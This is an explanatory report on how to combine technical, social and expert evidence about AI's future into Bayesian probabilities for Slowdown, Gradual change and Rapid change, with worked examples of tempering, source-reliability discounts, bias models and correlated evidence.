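# Turning technical and social evidence into probabilities for competing hypotheses about advanced AI

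## The hypotheses, the kinds of evidence and Bayes' rule

Forecasts about artificial intelligence draw on measurements that have no common unit. Researchers test what AI systems can do, statistical offices ask firms whether they use them, and economists and professional forecasters give probabilities. Bayesian inference is one way to combine this evidence. A person lists competing hypotheses about the future, estimates how probable the evidence would be under each, and shifts probability towards the hypotheses that made the evidence more probable.

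METR, an organisation that tests AI models, tracks the length of software task that the best systems finish about half the time. *AI Scenarios 2030* (UK Government Office for Science, 2026) reports that this length rose from roughly four minutes in March 2024 to twelve hours in February 2026, a factor of 180 in about two years. Meanwhile, the share of American businesses that reported using AI to the Census Bureau rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, a factor of 1.4 in about a year, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of the official series by the consultancy Kent Applied. One person might expect upheaval from METR's series while another expects an ordinary technology from the Census series. A reader who has to plan for the next few years would like a single set of probabilities that takes account of both.

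### Four kinds of evidence

Technical evidence, such as METR's task lengths, measures what AI systems can do or the inputs that go into them. Social evidence, such as the Census share, measures what people, firms and governments do about AI. Mixed evidence depends on both the system and its users. If programmers do comparable tasks with and without an AI assistant, the time they save reflects the quality of the model as well as their own skill and habits. Expert judgement is a person's stated probability or forecast, such as the 14% that economists gave to exceptionally rapid AI progress by 2030 in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. It partly overlaps with the other kinds, because an economist who answers 14% has presumably already seen some benchmark scores and adoption figures.

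This classification is convenient but not standard. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, uses expert surveys, prediction markets, the judgements of highly accurate forecasters, scaling analyses, and evidence from where investors put their money. The Government Office for Science uses six "critical uncertainties". In 2026 it moved job losses out of its adoption heading to avoid confusing how widely firms use AI with how AI affects employment.

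Some evidence could go under either the technical or the social heading. Spending on data centres, for example, is a decision by firms (social) and also an input to AI systems (technical). It can go under either heading, as long as it is entered only once. Entering it under both would be double counting, which means treating pieces of evidence that share a source or a cause as if they were independent. Evidence under the same heading can also disagree. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) gives a measure by which more than half of all businesses paid for an AI product or service in September 2026, about twice the Census share.

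### Three hypotheses for the years to 2029

The example hypotheses cover the period from late 2026 to the end of 2029.

- Slowdown: the growth of AI capabilities falls well below its 2024–2026 rate.
- Gradual change: capability growth continues, but the economic effects stay within the range of earlier technologies.
- Rapid change: capability growth continues or quickens, and the economic effects exceed that range.

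Two yes-or-no questions define the three hypotheses. The first is whether capability growth has fallen well below its 2024–2026 rate. If it has, the world is in Slowdown, regardless of the economic effects. If it hasn't, the second question is whether the economic effects have gone beyond those of earlier technologies. If they have, the world is in Rapid change. If they haven't, it is in Gradual change, even if capability growth has quickened. Each question has only one answer, so exactly one hypothesis is true.

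That holds only if the vague words are given numbers. "Well below" could mean less than half the earlier rate. On METR's measure, where task length grows by doubling, the doubling time would then have to more than double. For the economic boundary, average growth above 4% a year over two years or more could count as Rapid change, since the American economy grew by about 4% a year in the postwar boom, according to Morningstar's *AI Isn't the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*. A single year isn't enough, because growth can pass 4% in a rebound from a recession without any help from technology. Both boundaries are choices, and someone who worries mainly about jobs should probably base the economic boundary on employment.

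This report draws the line between Gradual and Rapid change at 4% growth, which makes its "Rapid" different from the Forecasting Research Institute's "rapid" scenario. Under that scenario, the median economist expects growth of only 3.3% by 2030 and the median AI expert expects 3.7%, according to Morningstar. Most of what those respondents have in mind would count here as Gradual change, so the economists' 14% cannot be used directly as a probability of Rapid change.

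Two questions are needed, rather than one scale from slow to fast, because a person can expect powerful systems soon and still expect firms to adopt them slowly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* treats this combination as a separate dimension of disagreement. The economists in the survey seem to hold a similar view. They gave a 61% probability to moderate or rapid progress, yet their growth forecasts barely rose above recent trends. Morningstar reports that in their written reasons they pointed to the time a technology takes to spread.

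Asking about capabilities first has a drawback, however. In Open Frontier, one of the Government Office for Science's scenarios, AI progress slows but job losses are still considerable. It falls under Slowdown, a name that suggests less disruption than the scenario involves. Splitting Slowdown by its economic effects would fix this, but it would add a fourth hypothesis to every calculation.

Published scenario sets often lack the properties that a probability calculation needs. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), written for the OECD, describes four scenarios in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. It finds too little evidence to discount any of them and assigns no probabilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the same four scenarios. The Government Office for Science also gives no likelihoods, and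 says its scenarios are not mutually exclusive because the real future may contain elements of each. Such scenarios suit a department testing a policy against several futures, but if two of them can both come true, their probabilities need not add up to 1.

The Forecasting Research Institute avoided the difficulty by asking which scenario would "most closely match" the world in 2030. With this wording, a world that fits none of the descriptions is counted under the nearest one. Economists put 47% on moderate progress and 14% on rapid progress. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) reports that they put 39% on slow progress, which brings the total to 100%.

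One objection to assigning probabilities at all is that deep uncertainty, as the Government Office for Science holds, differs from risk in that it does not go away when people collect more data or calculate probabilities. This is a fair warning about precision, but a less persuasive reason to have no probabilities, because an official who decides how much to spend on preparing for a take-off has already taken some view of how likely one is.

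A list of hypotheses needs an extra entry, "none of these", when it consists of particular scenarios rather than all the possible answers to a question. For example, "training data runs short" and "AI systems take over AI research" leave out many futures that nobody has thought of.

### Bayes' rule

Write H for a hypothesis and E for the evidence. The prior, P(H), is the probability of H before E comes in. The posterior, P(H | E), is its probability afterwards. The likelihood, P(E | H), is how probable E would be if H were true. For several hypotheses H₁, H₂, H₃ and so on, the rule is:

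P(Hᵢ | E) = P(E | Hᵢ) × P(Hᵢ) / Σₖ P(E | Hₖ) × P(Hₖ)

The Σ sign covers everything after it, so the denominator is the sum of likelihood times prior over all the hypotheses. Each hypothesis's posterior is its prior times its likelihood, divided by that sum so that the posteriors add up to 1. Arbital's *Odds form to probability form* notes that this division is valid only when no two hypotheses can both be true and the list covers every case.

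Take some invented numbers. Somebody starts with 20% on Slowdown, 40% on Gradual change and 40% on Rapid change. A benchmark score then makes a large jump, which had a probability of 0.3 under Slowdown, 0.6 under Gradual change and 0.9 under Rapid change. In the same order:

Prior × likelihood: 0.20 × 0.3 = 0.06; 0.40 × 0.6 = 0.24; 0.40 × 0.9 = 0.36; total 0.66

Posterior: 0.06 / 0.66 = 9%; 0.24 / 0.66 = 36%; 0.36 / 0.66 = 55%

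The probability of Gradual change fell from 40% to 36%, even though the jump was more likely than not under that hypothesis. The jump was more likely still under Rapid change, and probabilities that must add up to 1 cannot all rise. In general, a hypothesis gains probability when its likelihood is above the average of all the likelihoods, weighted by the priors. Here that average is the total, 0.66, and the likelihood for Gradual change was slightly lower, at 0.6. A hypothesis under which the evidence had only a 5% chance will gain if the evidence had a 1% chance under its rivals. So a commentator who says a result is just what his view predicted also needs to know what the other views predicted before he can tell whether the result supports his.

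The odds form makes the comparison explicit by taking two hypotheses at a time:

P(Hᵢ | E) / P(Hⱼ | E) = P(Hᵢ) / P(Hⱼ) × P(E | Hᵢ) / P(E | Hⱼ)

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the evidence favours Hᵢ over Hⱼ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* builds its rules on such ratios because the overall probability of the evidence is usually hard to assess, and it cancels out when one hypothesis's probability is divided by another's. In the example, the odds of Gradual change over Slowdown began at 2 to 1. The likelihood ratio was 0.6 / 0.3 = 2, so the odds rose to 4 to 1. The same jump in a benchmark doubled those odds but lowered the overall probability of Gradual change, so whether evidence supports a hypothesis depends on which alternatives it is compared with.

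Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, as Yudkowsky (2016), in *Bayes' rule*, sets out:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio

In base-2 logarithms, odds of 2 to 1 are 1 and odds of 4 to 1 are 2, so the comparison of Gradual change with Slowdown becomes 1 + 1 = 2. A likelihood ratio of one half would add −1, and a ratio of 1, which favours neither side, would add 0. Logarithms are useful for a long list of evidence because each item becomes one number to add, and a person who distrusts an item can shrink its number by multiplying it by a tempering weight between 0 and 1.

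Adding up the column is valid only if the items are independent within each hypothesis. *Bayesian updating in real life is mostly about understanding your hypotheses*, an essay on how people misapply the rule, illustrates this with a medical test. A sick patient who gets a false negative on one test is more likely than other sick patients to get another on a second test of the same kind, so the second negative adds less evidence than the first. The essay also gives an AI example. Suppose a theory did not lead its holder to expect that developers could steer GPT-4 as well as they did by training it on human feedback. That success counts against the theory, but later successes with other steering techniques count for less, because they are no longer surprising under the theory once the first technique has worked.

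Bayes' rule can give the relative odds of the listed hypotheses even when the list is incomplete. *Bayes' rule, odds form* illustrates this with a murder puzzle. The prior probabilities are 80% for Reverend Green, 8% for Miss White and 4% for Colonel Mustard, with 8% left for anyone else. The murder weapon was a wrench, which Green would have used with 60% probability, White with 90% and Mustard with 30%. Multiplying each suspect's prior by the probability of using a wrench gives 48%, 7.2% and 1.2%, or odds of 40 to 6 to 1, and these odds hold no matter who else might have done it.

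If the murderer is one of the named suspects, the probability that it is Green is 48 / 56.4, or 85%. But nobody knows how likely an unnamed murderer would be to use a wrench. If that likelihood were 100%, the reserve would keep all of its 8 points and Green's probability would drop to 48 / 64.4, or about 75%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the general result that a posterior calculated from an incomplete list is only an upper bound. Evidence can show that a named hypothesis is improbable, but eliminating its named rivals does not prove it, because a hypothesis that no one has formulated may fit the evidence better. Slowdown, Gradual change and Rapid change avoid this problem because they are defined to cover every possibility, though some of the difficulty returns in their likelihoods, as discussed later.

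### Where priors come from

Forecasters often base priors on the record of comparable cases, which they call a reference class. The best-known attempt for AI, Tom Davidson's 2021 *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, estimated when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. By AGI he meant programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagined someone who went into isolation when AI research began and had since learned only how many researchers and how much computing power the field had, and that AGI did not yet exist.

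He started from Laplace's rule for events with no track record. If each year counts as a trial, then after N failures and no success, the chance of success next year is 1 / (N + 2). Counting from 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop that launched the field, there had been 65 failures by 2021, so the chance for 2022 was 1 in 67. The same formula gives a chance of about 19% by 2036. But it gives implausibly high probabilities for the early years. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) points out that, by this rule, the people at Dartmouth should have expected AGI within a year with probability 50%, and within ten years with probability 91%.

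Davidson therefore replaced Laplace's one half with a much lower chance of success in the first year, which he took from four reference classes:

| Reference class | AGI by 2036 | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible goals of a serious research field | at least 1% | most |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | at most 9% | some |
| Other exciting technologies now under development | at most 9% | little |
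| Notable mathematical conjectures | 6% | least |

From these he settled on 4% by 2036. Under the formula, that corresponds to a chance of roughly 1 in 300 in the first year. He then allowed for the fast growth of the field. The estimate rises to 8% if a trial is a fixed percentage increase in the research done so far, and to 15% if it is a fixed percentage increase in computing power. He averaged these approaches and a few others to get a central estimate of 8%, with a range from 1% to 18%.

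Davidson's 8% estimate is now dated, and he acknowledged its limits at the time. His reference classes and their weights were highly subjective, and he deliberately left out how good AI systems were and how fast they were improving. He meant the outside view as a starting point, to be adjusted up or down with other evidence. Anyone starting from his estimate today would still need to account for everything that has happened since, and it is for AGI by 2036, which is not one of the three hypotheses. His method is more useful here than his number. He found only two good candidates for a technological change that transformed work and society, the Neolithic and the Industrial Revolution, and so short a list is at least a reason not to start with a high prior on Rapid change.

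Surveys can also supply priors. But respondents have usually seen the benchmarks, so using their answers as a prior and then updating on the same benchmarks counts that evidence twice.

The choice of prior odds matters more when the evidence is weak. Suppose reasonable people's prior odds of Rapid change against Gradual change range from 1:4 to 4:1, which is 20% to 80% if these are the only two hypotheses. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1000 in favour of Rapid change would bring everyone above 99%. With a ratio of 1.5, as in the benchmark example, they would end up between 27% and 86%, almost as far apart as before.

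### Likelihoods and the need to imagine each hypothesis as true

To find P(E | H), a person has to suppose that H is true, even if she thinks it unlikely, and ask what she would then expect to see. This is easy with a biased coin, but with hypotheses about the future of AI it takes most of the effort of updating. *Bayesian updating in real life is mostly about understanding your hypotheses* argues that people often skip this step.

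Two people can accept the same hypothesis and the same data but disagree about what the hypothesis implies. Someone who pictures Rapid change as every firm reorganising at once will think the rise in adoption from 17.3% to 24.6% is too modest to be probable under that hypothesis. But *AI 2027*, a published scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes AI systems that first automate AI research itself. In a world like that, a survey of all businesses in 2026 might look quite ordinary.

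We can handle this by averaging over the versions, weighting each by its probability. Suppose that, within Rapid change, the research-first version has a probability of 70% and the everywhere-at-once version 30%, and that the modest rise has a probability of 0.5 under the first and 0.1 under the second. The likelihood under Rapid change as a whole is then 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.38. (These numbers are again invented.) Slowdown needs the same treatment, because Hobbs and colleagues' account of how progress might stall includes diminishing returns from larger training runs, a shortage of computing resources and a fall in investment, and these would show up differently in the data. The problem of the unnamed murderer returns here, because nobody can list all the versions of each hypothesis, even though the three hypotheses together cover every case.

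The exact figure of 24.6% was improbable under every hypothesis because so many other figures were possible. This does no harm, since only the ratios between likelihoods matter, but it is easier to estimate the probability of a rise of between five and ten percentage points. The likelihood should be the probability that a person would have given to the rise beforehand, which is hard to judge now that everyone knows how the year turned out.

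The figures for 2026 also conflict less once one works out what to expect under each hypothesis. Capability growth continues under both Gradual change and Rapid change, so another year of steep gains in benchmark scores is evidence against Slowdown but does little to separate the other two. Slow adoption bears mostly on the economic question, and its strength as evidence there depends on how long a delay one expects under Rapid change. Steep gains together with slow adoption are roughly what one would expect under Gradual change. How much they should raise the probability of Gradual change depends on how likely the same combination is under the research-first version of Rapid change.

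## Ways to weight evidence by its kind

Under a strict reading of Bayes' rule, evidence needs no weight beyond its likelihood ratio. If a benchmark score and an adoption survey have the same likelihood ratios, they should change a person's probabilities by the same amount, even though one is technical evidence and the other social. *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing* (Fairfield and Charman, 2017) defends this position for political science, where researchers combine interviews, archives and statistics. The paper argues that classifying evidence is unnecessary unless it helps someone judge a likelihood.

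They express the likelihood ratio in decibels, as ten times its base-10 logarithm. A ratio of 1 is 0 dB, a ratio of 2 is about 3 dB, and a ratio of 10 is 10 dB. They suggest roughly 30 dB, a ratio of 1000, for evidence that decides between two hypotheses. They also cite the statistician I. J. Good, who thought people cannot reliably quantify a change in belief smaller than about 1 dB. The invented benchmark jump in the previous section favoured Rapid change over Gradual change by a ratio of 1.5, or 1.8 dB, which is not far above Good's limit.

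Giving a kind of evidence an extra weight therefore requires a reason, usually that the source may be unreliable, the study may be biased, or the result depends on something already counted. In principle, the likelihood should already account for all of these. If someone has estimated how probable it is, under each hypothesis, that a company would announce a record score, and has allowed for the chance that the company exaggerates, a further discount for "company announcements" would penalise the same flaw twice. But few people work out their likelihoods so thoroughly, and the methods in this section compensate for that.

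### Tempering

Tempering raises each likelihood to a power between 0 and 1:

P(Hᵢ | E₁, …, Eₙ) ∝ P(Hᵢ) × P(E₁ | Hᵢ)^w₁ × … × P(Eₙ | Hᵢ)^wₙ

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the last step is again to divide by the total. Each item of evidence has its own weight w, which must be the same for every hypothesis. Suppose an item has a likelihood of 0.6 under H₁ and 0.1 under H₂, a ratio of 6. With a weight of 0.5, the ratio becomes the square root of 6, or about 2.45. Someone who began at 50% on H₁ would then end up at 71% instead of 86%. A weight of 1 leaves Bayes' rule unchanged, and a weight of 0 gives the item no effect.

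One can read the weight as a number of observations. Two items, each with a ratio of 6 and a weight of 0.5, together count as much as one such item at full weight. *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification* (2022) interprets the exponent this way for neural network classifiers, as if the network had seen each label more or fewer times than it did.

The statistical case for tempering is that the model may be wrong. *Predictive performance of power posteriors* (McLatchie and Fong, 2024) notes that the ordinary posterior can be unreliable when the process that generated the data lies outside the set of models under consideration. Forecasts about AI are normally close to this situation, because nobody has a model that yields the probability of a benchmark score under Gradual change. The likelihoods are guesses, and tempering slows the rate at which a long list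 of them produces near certainty.

It is much harder to say what the weight should be, and a formula for it can be fragile. *I Know What I Don't Know* (2026) describes a method for reasoning from several pieces of evidence, and its worked example has an item that puts 80% on the answer "high". The example multiplies a confidence of 0.89 by a calibration factor of 0.79 to get a weight of 0.70, which lowers the 80% to 68%. However, the formula printed for the calibration factor gives 0.45, and it cannot give more than 0.5 for any input of this type. With 0.45, the weight is 0.40 and "high" drops to 54%. Both 54% and 68% look reasonable, so a reader could not notice the error from the result alone.

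Tempering also cannot change which hypothesis a single item favours, because it only moves the ratio towards 1, but it can change which hypothesis the combined evidence favours when items disagree. Suppose one item favours H₁ by 6 to 1 and another favours H₂ by 4 to 1. At full weight, they together favour H₁ by 1.5 to 1. If the first item has a weight of 0.5, the combined ratio is 2.45 / 4 = 0.61, which favours H₂. Someone who chooses the weights after seeing the evidence can get either result, so it seems wise to fix them beforehand.

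### Discounting an unreliable source

A different approach is to model what happens when a source is no good. Suppose that a report tracks the truth with probability r. Otherwise it is empty, and its probability is some number u whichever hypothesis is true. Then:

P(report | H) = r × P(E | H) + (1 − r) × u

Take the same likelihoods of 0.6 and 0.1, with r = 0.5 and u = 0.35, halfway between them:

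Under H₁: 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.475

Under H₂: 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.225

The ratio is 0.475 / 0.225 = 2.11, close to the 2.45 from tempering. The two methods differ more when the evidence is stronger. If the likelihood under H₂ were 0.006, the raw ratio would be 100. Tempering at 0.5 would reduce it to 10, but the reliability discount would reduce it to 2.67. With the discount, the ratio could not exceed 2.71 even if a sound source would never produce the report under H₂, because there is an even chance that the report is uninformative. That ceiling is appropriate for a striking claim from a doubtful source. Tempering is more suitable when the source is sound but one doubts one's own likelihoods.

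The value of u matters as much as r. If an empty report would have taken this form only 5% of the time, the ratio rises to 0.325 / 0.075 = 4.33. So a detailed claim that a careless source would rarely produce by accident keeps more of its evidential weight than a vague one.

Fairfield and Charman object to reliability scores because a source's motive to lie can depend on which hypothesis is true. In their example, a president's adviser says that congress agreed to negotiate a pension reform after the president appealed to the public. One hypothesis is that the appeal worked, and another is that the president's chief of staff bribed members of congress. If the appeal worked, the adviser's story is true and the adviser has little reason to lie, but if there were bribes, the story is false and the adviser has a strong reason to tell it. No single figure for the story's accuracy can therefore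 be right under both hypotheses. They advise treating the fact that this source made this statement as the evidence, and asking how probable that would be under each hypothesis.

The formula can account for this if u differs between hypotheses. A company whose progress had stalled might be keener to advertise a record score than one with plenty of other good news. Suppose H₁ is continued progress, H₂ is a stall, and an empty announcement has a probability of 0.2 under H₁ and 0.8 under H₂. The two likelihoods become 0.40 and 0.45, and their ratio falls to 0.89, so the announcement now counts slightly against continued progress. Neither tempering nor a fixed u can produce this reversal.

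*Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) points out that several reports from one source become dependent once one averages over the source's uncertain reliability, because if the source is unreliable, all its reports are unreliable together. For two reports like the one in the first example, discounting each separately gives a combined likelihood ratio of 2.11 × 2.11 = 4.46. If they share a source, the likelihoods are 0.5 × 0.6² + 0.5 × 0.35² = 0.241 and 0.5 × 0.1² + 0.5 × 0.35² = 0.066, and the ratio is only 3.64. A third party who just passes a report on adds no evidence.

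### Bias shared by studies of one kind

An honest, careful study can still be systematically wrong. For example, volunteers in a trial of an AI tool may be more enthusiastic than the average worker. A bias model splits a study's result into the true effect, a bias and random sampling error. Nobody knows the bias exactly, so the model assigns it a probability distribution.

Suppose that H₁ predicts a tool will save programmers 30% of their time, while H₂ predicts 10%. A study finds 30%, with a standard error of 5 points. If all the errors follow normal distributions, the likelihood ratio for H₁ over H₂ is:

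exp{ [(x − 10)² − (x − 30)²] / 2v }

Here x is the study's result minus the expected bias, and v is the variance of the sampling error plus the variance of the bias. The ratio depends heavily on what one assumes about the bias:

| Assumed bias | Ratio for H₁ over H₂ |
|---|---|
| None | 2981 |
| Average 0, standard deviation 10 points | 5.0 |
| The same, with an infinitely large sample | 7.4 |
| Average 10 points too high, standard deviation 10 | 1.0 |
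| Average 15 points too high, standard deviation 10 | 0.45 |

A larger sample removes sampling error but not the bias, so no study of this type can take the ratio beyond 7.4. If a study tends to overstate the effect by 15 points, a result of 30% is evidence for H₂, because under H₁ we would expect the study to report about 45%.

Hierarchical models extend this to many studies by including a bias shared by all studies of one kind and a further bias that each study may have of its own. With the numbers above and an average bias of zero, four studies of one kind that all find 30% have a combined ratio of 6.6 if they share their bias completely. Two studies of different kinds, with unrelated biases, have a combined ratio of 24.5 if both find 30%. An item's kind does not make it strong or weak, but items of the same kind are often wrong together, so agreement between kinds is harder to explain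 as error. This is probably the best argument for sorting evidence by kind.

Medical statisticians face this problem when they combine randomised trials with observational studies. In cross-design synthesis, they adjust each type of study for the known weaknesses of its design before pooling the results. A power prior tempers older or less relevant data. If an earlier study had 8 successes in 10 patients, a power of 0.5 makes it count as 4 successes in 5. Ibrahim and Chen published the method in 2000. *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering* (2026) cites their work on it, along with a paper that uses a powered likelihood to combine experimental and observational data.

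To estimate the size of a bias, a forecaster needs some record of how far earlier studies of the same kind missed the truth. For studies of how AI affects productivity, that record is short, and the tools change before anyone can complete it, so the forecaster will often have to guess the standard deviation of the bias. This is still better than guessing a weight directly, because other people can dispute a bias of 10 points with evidence.

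### Dependence between results

If two results each have a likelihood ratio of 4, their joint ratio is 16 if they are independent under each hypothesis, and 4 if the second merely repeats the first. The exact rule covers everything in between:

P(E₁ and E₂ | H) = P(E₁ | H) × P(E₂ | E₁, H)

The last term is the probability of the second result given both the hypothesis and the first result. Fairfield and Charman give the example of an informant who in December tells a researcher a story that a newspaper printed in May. A researcher who finds the article after the interview should be less surprised by it, even though the interview cannot have influenced the article, because the informant may well have read it. They add that whether pieces of evidence are dependent can vary with the hypothesis, so advice to look for "independent sources" is not enough.

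Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, use a version of the same rule to ask what a second piece of evidence adds to a claim C about the safety of an AI system:

P(C | E₁, E₂) / P(C | E₁) = P(E₂ | C, E₁) / P(E₂ | E₁)

A second piece of evidence supports a claim most when it would be surprising given the first piece alone, but unsurprising if the claim were also true. Another benchmark of the same coding skill usually doesn't meet this condition, because after one high score most people expect the next.

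For a group of similar results there is a convenient shortcut. If their errors are normal and have the same variance, and every pair has the same correlation ρ, then n results are worth this many independent ones:

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Five results correlated at 0.6 count as 5 / 3.4, or about 1.47, independent results. If each has a likelihood ratio of 4, multiplying them as though they were independent gives 1024, while the corrected figure is 4^1.47, or about 7.7. More results of the same type hardly help, because together they never count for more than 1/ρ independent results, where ρ is the correlation. Here that limit is 1.67.

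The shortcut also justifies a specific tempering weight. Giving each of the n results a weight of 1 / [1 + (n − 1)ρ], or 0.29 in this example, has the same effect. The four productivity studies with a shared bias have errors correlated at 0.8, so they count as 1.18 studies. Raising the single-study ratio of 4.95 to the power 1.18 gives 6.6, the same result as the bias model.

The formula is only approximate for yes-or-no reports. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated exact values for a simple world in which each report is right 65% of the time. They asked how many independent reports three agreeing reports from one source are worth:

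| Correlation between reports | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the formula | 3 | 1.88 | 1.36 | 1 |
| Exact value | 3 | 1.70 | 1.27 | 1 |

The error is small compared with the error in any guess at the correlation, ρ. People often count each source once instead, which is right only when the correlation is 1. At a correlation of 0.3, this discards 0.7 of a report.

Shao and colleagues also tested how an instruction to count each source once affected four language models' probability estimates from six reports by two sources. When reports from the same source were independent of each other, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction in all 744 problems, and their answers moved further from the correct posterior. GPT-6 Luna followed it in only 165 of the 744, and its answers improved. Claude Haiku 5.5 did worse with the instruction when the reports were independent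 and better when they were copies. A rule against double counting can therefore make estimates worse when the evidence is independent. For forecasts about AI, it would be a mistake to count all benchmark results as one piece of evidence just because they are all technical.

### Case evidence and statistics in political science

Like AI forecasters, political scientists have to combine different kinds of evidence. They often have a handful of interviews and documents about one event, along with statistics on many countries. Two Bayesian schools combine these differently.

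Fairfield and Charman weight evidence only through likelihoods. In one of their examples, a Chilean reform of 2005 ended a tax subsidy for the rich. Fairfield's explanation is that the right-wing opposition accepted the reform because the president had publicly challenged it to live up to its own words about inequality. One rival explanation is that the opposition accepted it because of Chile's consensual institutions. Another is that the opposition's wealthy supporters had less to lose by then. Informants from the governing coalition said that the opposition had blocked the same measure several times before. Fairfield and Charman give this testimony 30 dB against the institutional explanation, because the institutions were the same in the earlier years, but only 3 dB against the explanation about wealthy supporters.

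They then consider interviews with the former president and a finance official, both of whom credited the challenge. They treat the interviews as a single item because the two men had presumably discussed the matter, and they give it 10 dB against each rival. Together, the blocked reforms and the interviews total 40 dB against one rival and 13 dB against the other, or odds of 10,000 to 1 and 20 to 1 before any prior. The same testimony is decisive against one rival and weak against another, so a single weight for "interviews" would have been wrong for at least one comparison.

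Humphreys and Jacobs (2015), in *Mixing Methods*, start from the statistics instead. Their framework assigns each case to a hidden type, according to whether the cause would produce the outcome, prevent it or make no difference. Correlations across cases help estimate how common each type is, and clues within a case help identify that case's type. The framework also updates beliefs about how informative the clues are.

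The *Supplementary Materials* to the article give the example of economic crises and the collapse of authoritarian regimes. Suppose that crises hit half of all regimes at random. One hypothesis is that a regime collapses if and only if a crisis hits it, and the other is that half of all regimes collapse whether or not there is a crisis. Each hypothesis starts at 50%. A researcher samples two regimes and finds one with a crisis and a collapse, and one with neither. The probability of this sample is 1/2 under the first hypothesis and 1/8 under the second, so the likelihood ratio is 4 and the posterior probability that crises cause collapse is 4/5.

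In another of their illustrations, a clue from inside the regime that collapsed has a probability of 0.1 if the outcome was bound to happen. If the cause produced the outcome, the clue's probability is unknown and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, which averages 0.5. The clue is therefore 5 times as likely to be found if the cause produced the outcome. Combined with the two-regime sample, this gives odds of 4 × 5 = 20 to 1, or 95%, in favor of the cause. Finding the clue also raises its expected probability in a crisis-driven collapse from 0.5 to about 0.66, so the same clue would be stronger evidence in the next case.

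Fairfield and Charman find the Humphreys and Jacobs framework more complicated than necessary for explaining one event. They note that within a single case only the average probability of a clue matters, so spreading the probability evenly from 0 to 1 gives the same answer as using 0.5. The added complexity helps when there are many cases and the lessons of one carry over to the next. This suggests that the framework suits questions about how thousands of firms adopt AI. Direct likelihoods are probably better for choosing between Slowdown, Gradual change and Rapid change, because that choice concerns a history that will happen only once.

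Both schools need someone to supply the numbers, and the political scientist Sherry Zaks has objected that a researcher's own sense of how strong the evidence is can easily inflate the result. López, Bowers and Gajardo Cooper (2026) illustrate the problem in *A Fully Specified Bayes Factor Range for Hypothesis Testing and Sensitivity Analysis*. A researcher has twelve observations, of which eight ordinary ones and a revealing memo support her hypothesis and three ordinary ones count against it. She gives each ordinary observation a likelihood ratio of 5 and the memo 50, so her combined ratio is 156,250 in favor. A colleague agrees about which observations support the hypothesis but uses ratios of 1.5 and 2, and gets 15.2. Starting from even odds, she is more than 99.999% sure of the hypothesis and he is 94% sure.

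López and colleagues propose using that agreement and counting observations without rating them. In their model, the researcher's hypothesis implies that more than half of all the evidence anyone could find would favour it, and the rival implies that at most half would. If every share within each range is equally likely, nine favourable observations out of twelve support the researcher's hypothesis by 20.7 to 1. If a critic may choose the share that suits the rival best, the ratio falls to 2.7. To give an observation more weight, the researcher counts it several times, and counting the memo ten times raises the two ratios to 2337 and 143.

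The model also measures how biased the search for evidence would have to be to overturn the conclusion. Without extra weight on the memo, a search only 1% more likely to turn up a favourable observation than an unfavourable one would bring the ratio down from 20.7 to 20, the authors' threshold for dismissing the rival hypothesis. With the memo counted ten times, favourable observations would have to be 2.33 times as easy to find. This bias is probably a concern for anyone who gathers evidence about AI from the news, because a record score attracts more coverage than a model that failed to improve.

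Counting also has a drawback, because it treats a vague remark and a decisive experiment as equals unless someone adds a weight, which is again a judgement. Counting does not settle disputes about the strength of evidence, but it shows whether the conclusion depends on them. Barrett and colleagues report similar unease in engineering. Of 19 interviewees who work on safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough), 13 had a negative view of putting numbers on confidence and one had a positive view.

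### Quality ratings

Medicine has a well-established system, GRADE, for ranking evidence by kind. Reviewers rate a body of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Randomised trials normally start at high and observational studies at low, and reviewers then lower the rating for flaws such as risk of bias or disagreement between studies.

Such a rating can't replace a likelihood ratio as a weight, because it describes how far to trust a result, not which hypothesis the result favours. Two equally careful trials can earn the same rating even if one finds that a drug works and the other finds that it doesn't. The steep benchmark gains discussed earlier may deserve the top rating, but their likelihood ratio would be high against Slowdown and near 1 between Gradual and Rapid change.

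A high rating also can't make up for a lack of relevance. If a result is equally probable under two hypotheses, its ratio is 1, and raising 1 to any power leaves it at 1. A rough piece of evidence with a ratio of 20 and a weight of 0.3 still has a ratio of about 2.5 after tempering, so it separates the hypotheses better than the most careful study whose result was equally probable under both. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes Adam, a robot that ran its own experiments on yeast genes and was designed to apply this idea by selecting experiments that discriminate among competing hypotheses.

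Quality ratings can still help set the quantities in the earlier formulas. A poor rating for risk of bias is a reason to widen the distribution of the bias, and a source's poor record of honesty is a reason to lower r. But GRADE's levels have no fixed numerical values, so anyone who translates "low" into a weight of 0.3 is making up that number. A flaw already counted in r or the bias should not also reduce the weight. Applying a reliability discount of 0.5 and then a tempering weight of 0.5 reduces the original ratio of 6 to 1.45, which is right only if the two numbers represent different doubts.

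### Strong evidence and high posteriors

A high posterior can come from strong evidence or from a high prior. Someone who moves from 0.90 to 0.92 has raised their odds from 9:1 to 11.5:1, on evidence with a likelihood ratio of only 1.28. Someone who moves from 0.10 to 0.50 has seen evidence with a ratio of 9, yet still regards the question as open. Barrett and colleagues warn that in safety cases, a claim may look well supported after a test because its probability was already high, even though the test contributed little.

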